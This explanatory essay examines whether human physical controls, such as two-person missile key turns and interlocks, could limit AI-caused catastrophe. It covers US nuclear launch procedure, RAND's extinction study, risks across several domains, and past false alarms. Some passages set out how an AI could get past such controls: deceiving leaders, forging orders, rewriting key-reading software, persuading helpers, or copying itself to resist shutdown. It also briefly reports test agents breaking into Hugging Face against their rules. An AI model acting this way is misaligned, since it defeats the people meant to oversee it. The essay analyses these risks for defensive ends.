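# Human physical controls, such as launch authorisation, as a safeguard against catastrophe caused by automated systems

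## What is a human physical control, and how does a nuclear launch pass through one?

A human physical control is a requirement that a person perform a bodily act, such as turning a key or closing a switch, before a system can take an action with very large consequences. The best-known examples are in nuclear forces, and industrial plants and medical machinery have simpler ones. In debates about artificial intelligence, some people now argue that these controls limit what any automated system could destroy. If a missile cannot leave its silo until two people turn keys, they argue, no computer program can fire it alone. How far this is true depends a good deal on what the person holding the key has to decide and on whether turning it has any physical effect.

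The American procedure for launching land-based missiles is a good example of such a control to study closely. Secrecy surrounds every nuclear arsenal, but the United States has released more doctrine, testimony and declassified documents than any other nuclear power, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019).

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automated weapons describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to acting on it. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person authorises the specific action. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts unsupervised.

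These terms usually come with a reference to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive that set American policy on the subject. The directive never uses the word "loop". Its glossary sorts weapons by function:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by a human operator". This corresponds to a human in the loop.
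- An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This corresponds to a human on the loop.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, attributes a phrase about human "selection and authorization" to the Department's 2012 definition. The phrase does not appear in the directive, though it is close in meaning to the directive's wording.

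Under the 2012 text, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if it finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, ranks them, brings them to the operator's attention and times the shot, provided a person decides which target to engage. A homing missile that locks on after launch also qualifies if crews use it in a way that makes it likely to encounter only the targets they chose. A human can therefore be in the loop while machines do nearly everything except choose the target.

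American policy on autonomous weapons has been changing. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive and changed "human operator" to "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June 2026 to update the directive again. That month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a hasty revision might reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. A Bloomberg report, carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, found that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes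 an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In older terms, the human would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The doctrine covers military targeting in general, while nuclear launch has its own chain of authority.

### From the president to the silo

That chain runs through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

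Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the first formal statement of this power to a 1948 National Security Council paper and the most recent to a 2024 Defense Department report. According to Wellerstein, no statute specifies who may order nuclear use or how, and the practice began with President Truman's order of 10 August 1945 that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval. The president can ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

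Bruce Blair, who had served in a Minuteman launch crew, described the steps in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, an article from early 2018. In his account, the sequence begins with a conference call, which the president can start at any hour through the military aide who carries the "football", a satchel containing the war plans and a single page showing the main options. The satchel has no launch button. The Brookings *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* lists communication tools among its contents, but according to a caption in Blair's article it contains none. The head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options and their consequences. Other advisers may or may not be on the line. Blair reports that in exercises and in real alerts over North Korean and other missile activity, word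 often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them checked in. If warheads seem to be on their way, the president has only minutes to decide.

The president then picks an option, usually a ready-made one, and has to prove who he is. Officers in the Pentagon war room, who have been listening and may already have begun drafting the order, ask him for a code printed on a card called the "biscuit". Checking the code takes seconds and confirms only his identity, not whether the order is wise.

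Accounts differ on whether anyone besides the president must confirm a launch order. According to Brookings, the defence secretary or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president. Blair writes that the defence secretary does not confirm or approve the order in any way. Wellerstein agrees with Blair, citing statements by William Perry, a former defence secretary. It seems safer to assume that nobody else has to confirm the order.

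Next the war room formats the order and sends it over several channels at once, which takes a couple of minutes. The message is shorter than a tweet. It contains the war plan, the time to begin, a code that unlocks the weapons, and a second code that the crews compare with one in their own safe. By Blair's account, the order goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews who fire the weapons, and senior commanders receive it at the same moment, too late to interfere. The Congressional Research Service and Brookings both describe Strategic Command as the body that carries out the order. The difference affects whether a general could stop a launch by refusing, because in Blair's account no general stands between the Pentagon and the crews.

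Two officers wait in each underground launch centre. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), Blair recalled a night during the Cold War when a message from the Pentagon told him and his crewmate in Montana to get ready to fire. They opened the safe, took out the launch keys and authentication codes, and strapped themselves into their chairs. According to a Radiolab description of the training, quoted in *Checks on the president's ability to fire nuclear weapons* (2021), when a launch order comes, each officer decodes the message separately, one reads out the result, and the other confirms it. Both then turn their keys at the same time, which one officer could not do alone even with both keys.

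When the crew checks the codes in a launch order, a match shows only that the message came from somebody who has those codes. The war room and its alternate command centres hold all of them, and the president's biscuit plays no part in the check. As Blair says, the crew assumes that the president authorised the order.

Descriptions of the Minuteman force usually add that a single crew's key turn counts as one vote, and that an immediate launch needs votes from any two of the several launch centres in a squadron. This is the common account of the Cold War arrangement. Brookings notes that details of the present system remain classified, so the two-vote rule is a less reliable description of current practice than the steps above.

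From there the process is electronic. Blair says the crew's checklist takes a little over a minute and estimates that as many as 400 missiles could be out of their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Strategic Command could try to send a termination order, but he thinks it would almost certainly arrive too late.

| Step | Who or what performs it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the situation and brief the options | Head of Strategic Command, other advisers if present | Human judgement, resting partly on electronic sensors |
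| Decide whether and how to strike | President | Human judgement |
| Match the president's code | President and war room officers | Human execution |
| Format and send the order | War room officers and communications links | Human execution, then electronic |
| Compare the order's code with the one in the safe | Two launch officers | Human execution |
| Turn the keys | Two launch officers together | Human execution |
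| Carry the signal to the silo and ignite the missile | Cables, computers, firing circuits | Electronic |

All the judgement about whether to launch is in the first two rows. The people lower down perform physical acts that a launch requires, but their job is to check that an order is genuine, and they have no role in deciding whether it is a good one. Military law obliges them to obey lawful orders and lets them presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently not. Harold Hering, an Air Force major in missile training in the 1970s, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. Wellerstein takes the case to show that the officer in the silo does not have the standing to make that judgement, and he thinks most people would accept this even if they dislike how Hering was treated.

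The key turn is fully a human physical control, but it involves little human decision. A machine that could not turn the keys would be stopped at the sixth row. But if it could send the crews a well-formed order, or give the president false information, it might not need to turn them itself, because the people further down the chain are trained to carry on.

### Two people, and a code held elsewhere

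The simultaneous key turn applies the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains the rule's purpose by distinguishing the legal authority to use nuclear weapons, which is held at a high level, from the physical ability to use them, which belongs to whoever has the weapon. Splitting that ability between people makes it more likely that the weapons go off only when the proper authority orders it. How much protection the second person adds in practice depends on how independently the two behave.

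Two officers who agree with each other can defeat the rule. A permissive action link guards against this. It is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a code held elsewhere. The unlock code in Blair's launch message serves the same purpose for missile crews. They have the keys and the missiles, but until the order supplies the code, they lack the means to launch as well as the permission. Erin Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, dates the use of these locks on American weapons to the 1960s. In the first years after the Second World War, Truman controlled the bombs more crudely, by keeping them in civilian custody rather than giving them to the armed forces.

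Neither device restrains the president. Both exist to make sure that a launch happens on presidential orders and on nobody else's.

### Always and never

Nuclear planners want a weapon to always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. The conflict between these goals is known as the always/never dilemma. Every lock helps prevent unauthorised use but makes authorised use somewhat less reliable, because a lock that can stop an impostor can also stop a legitimate crew if its code arrives garbled or one of its members is dead.

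Adding requirements can make an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also makes a valid order more likely to fail. As an invented example, suppose an order has to pass five requirements, each of which works properly 99 times in 100, and suppose the failures are unrelated. A valid order gets through with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. With ten requirements, the figure drops to about 90%. If each requirement also stops 99 in 100 unauthorised attempts, the chance that an attempt gets past all five is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. This last result depends heavily on the failures being unrelated, and in real organisations they often are not. One corrupted code system, for example, could open several locks at once. Still, the trade-off explains why an engineer worried about accidents keeps adding locks and why a commander worried about a surprise attack objects. Wellerstein records that military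 commanders did at times resist such measures, especially the technical ones, for fear that an enemy would doubt the weapons could be used.

Designers reduce this tension through redundancy. Sending the order over several channels prevents a single broken link from blocking it. If votes from any two launch centres are enough to launch, a squadron can still fire after losing one centre, while a lone rogue crew cannot fire immediately.

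The "always" half is also tested regularly. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes a Strategic Command measure of the probability that crews "receive a valid Emergency Action Message and perform all necessary actions" to commit a weapon. The tests behind such figures include simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. The Institute finds that analysts keep this figure separate from the figure for the weapon's reliability, so the overall probability that an order produces the intended result is unknown. Nobody could run an equivalent test of the "never" half, because it concerns an event that should not happen even once in the life of the arsenal, so there would be no occurrences to count.

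### Submarines and Pakistan

Missiles in silos sit at known locations, which is the main reason for launching them fast. A submarine on patrol, by contrast, is hard to find and, Blair writes, can wait for months for direction. He estimates that American submarines could fire about 15 minutes after the president's order. If an order arrived with no prior rise in alert, he adds, they would surface to confirm that it was valid, giving up some concealment for a check that has no counterpart in the silos.

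Submarines pose another problem for the designer because they are difficult to contact when submerged. War on the Rocks lists them among the systems that complicate the always/never dilemma. A crew that needs a code from shore can't launch if an enemy destroys the transmitters first, but if everything needed to launch is on board, the "never" requirement depends on the crew's discipline.

On paper, Pakistan involves more people in a launch than the United States, where one person decides and two turn keys. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) reports that a Pakistani launch requires consensus in a council modelled on a board of directors. Pakistan is also the only state in which Wellerstein has heard of a three-person rule for handling weapons. But he judges that authority in practically every nuclear-armed state appears to rest with a single leader,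 so a formal need for consensus may be a poor guide to how a general or prime minister would behave in a crisis. Even less is clear about Russia. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, three officials have access to the codes, but outsiders do not know whether all three must act. Russia also has Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that Soviet engineers built for retaliation after the loss of the leadership.

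### A broken circuit, and a key that software reads

Two keys can look identical on a console, but one may let a person block a computer from acting while the other only sends the computer a signal.

In the first design, the key is part of the circuit that delivers power to the firing mechanism. When the key is off, a gap in the circuit stops the current. A microwave oven's door works the same way. Opening it separates contacts in the power supply, so the control panel can't start the oven. Engineers call such a device an interlock because it makes an action physically impossible until a condition is met.

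In the second design, the key changes a signal. A program reads the signal and, if its other conditions are met, closes a relay that delivers the power. The gear selector in many electric cars works like this. In normal use the two designs behave the same, since nothing happens until the key turns. But because the program controls the relay in the second design, a coding error, a corrupted memory cell or an intruder who can rewrite the program could close it with the key still at "off". Only code enforces the requirement for a human hand, so the safeguard is only as strong as the protection around that code.

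An interlock can fail if its contacts weld shut, a technician bridges the gap with wire, or someone turns the key for a bad reason. But these failures require a physical fault or a person, and a program confined to a computer can cause them only through people or another machine.

Minuteman does not fit neatly into either category. The crew sits miles from the silos, so the two officers' key turn sends a signal that equipment at the silo must receive and act on, rather than directly closing a gap in the missile's firing circuit. At the silo, the missile is protected by the secrecy of the codes and by whatever hardware keeps the circuit open until the right code arrives. How much of that protection is physical and how much is software is not public.

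Launch controls may be coming to rely more on software. Dumbacher reports that most upgrades in the current modernisation of American nuclear weapons replace analogue equipment with digital, without necessarily adding machine learning. Such an upgrade could keep every safe, key and two-person crew in place, yet turn a contact that once carried current into an input that a program reads. For the weapons covered by its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense told designers to build appropriate safeties into both hardware and software, but did not specify which of them must work when the software fails.

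## Why would human hands limit an AI-caused catastrophe, and which catastrophes need them?

A physical switch that software cannot operate prevents a program from causing damage only if the program needs that switch to cause it. Launching a missile from a silo requires something close to such a switch, but a computer virus can do damage without one. The claim that human physical controls limit what AI could destroy therefore depends largely on the type of catastrophe, and it also assumes several things about the people who operate the controls.

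### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The catastrophe requires a physical act.
2. Only people can perform that act.
3. Those people will refuse when they should.
4. The arrangement will last.

If all four hold for a particular catastrophe, an AI system cannot cause it, however capable the system becomes.

Different evidence bears on each premise. Whether a catastrophe needs a physical act depends on how weapons, laboratories and power networks operate. Whether only people can perform the act depends on the state of robotics and on wiring, since software can bypass a key that only sends it a signal. The premise about refusal has the most evidence, and probably the most mixed. It includes false alarms, such as the 1983 alert that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged to be false, along with industrial accidents, operator error rates,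 and experiments on how readily people defer to machines or are persuaded by them. Whether the arrangement lasts depends on military competition and on promises that governments have made and could withdraw.

Missile crews may not refuse when they should, because they check only whether an order is genuine. If someone deceives the president into sending a genuine order, a crew that does its job perfectly will launch. Only the president could have refused in that case, so the two-key requirement adds no protection.

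The argument is strongest when an act needs several particular people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system must win over ten named officials, who decide independently and each have a 90% chance of agreeing. All ten agree with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the system will probably fail even though each official is easy to win over. If instead any one of 500 strangers would do, and each has only a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Missile crews and the officers who send them orders are closer to the ten officials, while people who could run an errand or do some laboratory work for pay are closer to the 500 strangers. Real people don't decide independently, however. If all ten officials see the same false report, they may well all comply, and the protection shrinks towards that of a single person.

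AI systems also depend on people to keep their machines running, which gives people a less obvious form of control. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so a system that killed its maintainers would soon stop. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug. They argue that a system far cleverer than its makers could spread copies of itself through the internet or talk people into leaving it on. The copies would still need computers that somebody powers and repairs, so copying makes a shutdown harder without ending the dependence. A bigger weakness seems to be that the dependence restrains only a system that plans to keep operating, and would not stop a program from starting a war through an error.

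### RAND's study of human extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the research organisation RAND published in May 2025, is the most thorough attempt to work out what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* as an analysis by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician of what each scenario would take. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report at length, but calls the exercise wargaming.

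The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". To disprove it, a scenario had to end in the death of every human, not just the collapse of society. The team examined whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

For nuclear war, the report considers three routes. A government might deliberately put AI into the decision chain. An AI might deceive the people in that chain, either with "soft" disinformation about an enemy's intentions or "hard" disinformation such as falsified technical data. Or, in a future with weak safeguards, an AI might take control without permission, which the report expects would happen through computer networks rather than physical access. The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing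 constraints to cause extinction".

The nuclear finding is mainly about the size of the arsenals, and it gives very little support to the view that human controls would prevent a launch. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could fire all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. This reasoning would hold just as well if computers controlled every silo.

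The team could not determine whether the pathogen scenario is a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would have to release the disease and then find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. According to the report, it would need either human help or "generally capable robotics" to do any of this physical work.

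In the geoengineering scenario, someone manufactures gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it describes AI's possible role as unclear.

Across the three scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need all of the following:

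- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes shutting down AI development, and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and AI safety research.

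Human physical controls matter most to the item on RAND's list about key physical systems. The next item, persuasion and concealment, describes how an AI system might get past those controls. The list therefore supports the view that people are an obstacle to an AI-caused catastrophe, but one that a persuasive enough system could remove.

### Replies to RAND

The fullest reply, the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), came a month later and objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This criticism of the study's design seems right. The hypothesis covered all possible scenarios, so passing three tests would support it only weakly, and by RAND's own account it may have failed the one on geoengineering. The three methods could also be combined. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, RAND says that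 a pathogen might not need to be so lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

The Observatory's main objection is that extinction is the wrong test, because those who seize power rarely kill everybody. It points out that nine million Dutch people surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace. The Observatory also notes that RAND regarded deception and unauthorised control as serious routes to nuclear use, and considered them less than existential only because it thought humanity would survive a nuclear winter.

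A commenter on the post defended the RAND report, saying that it had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone and that critics should offer a concrete strategy it had missed. In the commenter's view, losing control of an AI does not make nuclear weapons any better at wiping people out. The Observatory replied that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another.

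The Rotterdam comparison is weaker than it looks as an answer to the argument from human hands. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb the next city. An AI with no soldiers or robots would first have to acquire the means to make a comparable threat, which physical controls are supposed to prevent. The Observatory also argues, more directly, that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people. That would work for tasks that a stranger can do, but much less well for turning a key in a guarded launch centre.

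The Observatory is clearly right, though, about how high to set the bar for nuclear war. Vermeer himself calls an AI-initiated nuclear war "cataclysmic". A finding that some people would survive will do little to reassure anyone who wants to prevent a war that kills hundreds of millions.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of anything. By this definition, a society whose food deliveries keep failing has lost some control, even if the software responsible is far less capable than a person. The definition also covers many failures that are not catastrophes, so it does not show that a disaster is likely. It does draw attention to a kind of harm that a launch key cannot prevent, because the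 key only stops a machine from starting something, and this harm occurs when something people rely on stops.

### Would leaders hand over the decision?

In a King's College London study, language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) responds that no government will give a model control of such weapons. A trustworthy system would have to resist enemies who tampered with its inputs, which has proved very hard to achieve, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. There are also legal and diplomatic barriers, including an American statute and an understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi.

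These obstacles could all weaken with time, as AI Frontiers accepts for the technological and legal ones. It mainly argues that a president who would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice will not let one decide whether to fight a nuclear war, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Armed forces want AI to find and strike many moving targets quickly, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago.

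This is a good argument about leaders who expect to be alive and in charge. It works less well for a leader who fears that the first enemy strike will kill him, because automatic retaliation would carry out his decision after his death. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Perimeter system (the "dead hand") as a precedent. They think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that a race for more capable AI would add to the pressure by leaving less time to decide in a crisis.

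The AI Frontiers essay supports the premise that people will keep the decision to launch, but it also gives reasons to doubt that they will decide well and refuse when they should. It argues that AI makes nuclear war more likely by feeding an arms race, by spreading deception and false confidence, and by guiding weapons that are harder to detect early. Leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond. Boost-glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, could cut that to less than ten minutes.

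### Five kinds of catastrophe

How much a catastrophe needs human hands varies a great deal from one domain to another.

| Domain | Human act | Whose act, and what makes it necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Required | Leaders, war room officers and crews, because of codes, procedures and hardware |
| Biological agents | Required for now | Anyone with the skills, because robots cannot yet do all the work |
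| Power grids | Customary | Control-room staff, because utilities choose to keep them in charge |
| Autonomous weapons | Customary | Commanders and operators, because policy gives them a role |
| Cyberattack | Absent | Nobody, once a system has access to a network |

The argument is strongest for nuclear launch, because no one else can stand in for the people who hold the codes and keys. The remaining doubt is about the information they act on. In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) and the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on risks from AI, brought experts together to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The experts thought policy could considerably reduce the resulting risks, and that AI could help lower nuclear danger in some areas.

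A biological attack also needs human hands, but for a much less dependable reason. People are needed because growing and handling organisms is physical work, not because a physical control blocks the program. Robots would have to become generally capable before they could replace them, according to RAND, as quoted in The Sociable. The people involved don't need to hold any office or know what they are contributing to, which puts them among the 500 strangers. Some would help willingly. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical survey, distinguishes the danger of accidents and misuse from that of AI systems with their own goals, and notes that AI could make such weapons easier for people to create. The need for human hands is no safeguard when a person wants to carry out the attack and the AI only advises.

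Robots could remove even this much protection. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and says that existing good practice for computer-controlled machines could reduce the danger. The warning is still a reason not to treat the shortage of capable robots as a safeguard. Nobody designed the shortage for that purpose, and manufacturers are working to end it.

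In power grids, protective relays open circuit breakers automatically within a fraction of a second of a fault, because a person would be too slow. Control room staff handle many slower decisions, but they usually act by sending a command through software to equipment miles away. An intruder who can send the same command doesn't need the staff. Attackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine this way in December 2015, and crews restored supply partly by operating substation equipment by hand. Human hands were more useful there for recovery than for prevention. A RAND report on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, includes a scenario in which AI controls robots and drones as well as the control systems for water and power. The scenario doesn't show that existing grids would be easy to take over. But each utility chooses whether to require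 a person's approval for a switching operation, and that requirement protects the grid only where equipment enforces it.

The human role in autonomous weapons is a matter of policy. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not say that a person must approve each shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, so this human control determines whether a weapon exists, long before any particular attack. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, as it did in 2023.

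Whether a drone needs a person to fire its weapon is an engineering decision, since the computer that already steers it could also be connected to the weapon. The pace of recent war encourages less human involvement. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, using AI to track and sort possible targets. This averages about one strike every four minutes. Many officers share such work, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, but at that pace commanders might want to supervise strikes rather than approve each one. Present autonomous weapons are probably too few and too expensive to cause a global catastrophe by themselves. The greater danger is that they could start or widen a war between nuclear powers.

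The argument fails most plainly for cyberattacks. Once a system can run programs and reach a network, every step of an attack can be electronic. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence of AIs knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them. People had set up the test, but the intrusion didn't require anyone to operate a physical control.

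The incident was a serious breach but a long way from a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems. How much harm a cyberattack does will depend on whether the compromised computers can operate valves and breakers directly or still need someone at the site to move a lever.

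## Have people prevented mistaken launches?

People have recognised false reports of nuclear attack several times, and no country has fired a nuclear weapon because of one. But in the five best-known false alarms, nobody ordered a missile crew to turn its keys. Most of the people who stopped these alarms were officers watching screens, and they usually did it by comparing reports from different machines. The record is therefore better evidence about how people check information than about the physical controls on the weapons.

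False alarms are most dangerous when a country plans to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. This saves missiles that an enemy might otherwise destroy in their silos, but the country may start a nuclear war because of a mistaken sensor reading. A country that waits for the first explosions has much better evidence of an attack, but it loses whatever they destroy.

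### Two kinds of sensor

The United States watches for missile attacks with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. Some minutes later, radars on the ground detect the missile by bouncing radio waves off it. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated a series of alarms, describe this pairing as an important cross-check on ambiguous data. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can look like a rocket motor to a satellite's infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

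Waiting for the second reading leaves less time to respond. A long-range missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to reach the United States. A missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts that officers would use to confirm the attack.

In 1980, four command posts watched for an attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, received data from every sensor and sent its analysis to the other three. These were the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer at Strategic Air Command could compare NORAD's analysis with the data from those sensors.

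When a report looked suspicious, the posts held a conference call. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine calls between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to the next level, a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The highest level, a Missile Attack Conference, included the president, and by 1980 nobody had convened one.

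One of the four conferences was held on 3 October 1979, after a radar mistook a falling piece of rocket for a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call about it at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he might have left.

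### The moon, a simulated attack and a faulty chip

In October 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says people quickly understood the report was false. In a popular retelling, a senior NORAD officer asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York, which made an attack on the United States seem unlikely. Little firm evidence shows how long the officers took or what else they checked, and nothing suggests that they came near a launch decision.

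The false alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, and its computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the software had fed the live display. The Archive reports that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

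Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the response in a secret memo to Carter, filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches to match those on the screen, and that the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. A Threat Assessment Conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after it began. By then NORAD had sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

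Officers were able to reject this warning because they had other sensors to check. They could not have dismissed it from the display alone. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the display had the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. One would expect this from a simulation designed for realism.

Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) also describes a full alert of both forces. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's account is probably right. He had reasons to be reassuring, but he was writing secretly to the president within two weeks of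 the alarm. The later accounts may confuse this alarm with the next one, when bomber crews did start their engines.

That alarm came from a faulty chip costing less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens showed nothing wrong because they got their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending out.

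On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that the screen showed 2,020 long-range missiles six minutes after the first warning. Six minutes after that, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles, then another 220 that had supposedly already landed.

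Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were receiving warnings of different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. The conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first warning, slightly longer than a Soviet missile would have taken to arrive.

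Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. Bomber crews started their engines again, because Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert them on any sign of attack. New instructions issued after this second alert required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the sensors before alerting crews. There was a human in the loop on both days, but his instructions left him little room for judgement.

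The two senators concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, because sending crews to their aircraft was a precaution and a launch needed many further steps. They seem right about the command posts, but the false report may have travelled further by telephone. The Archive quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary, that retells Brzezinski's account. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

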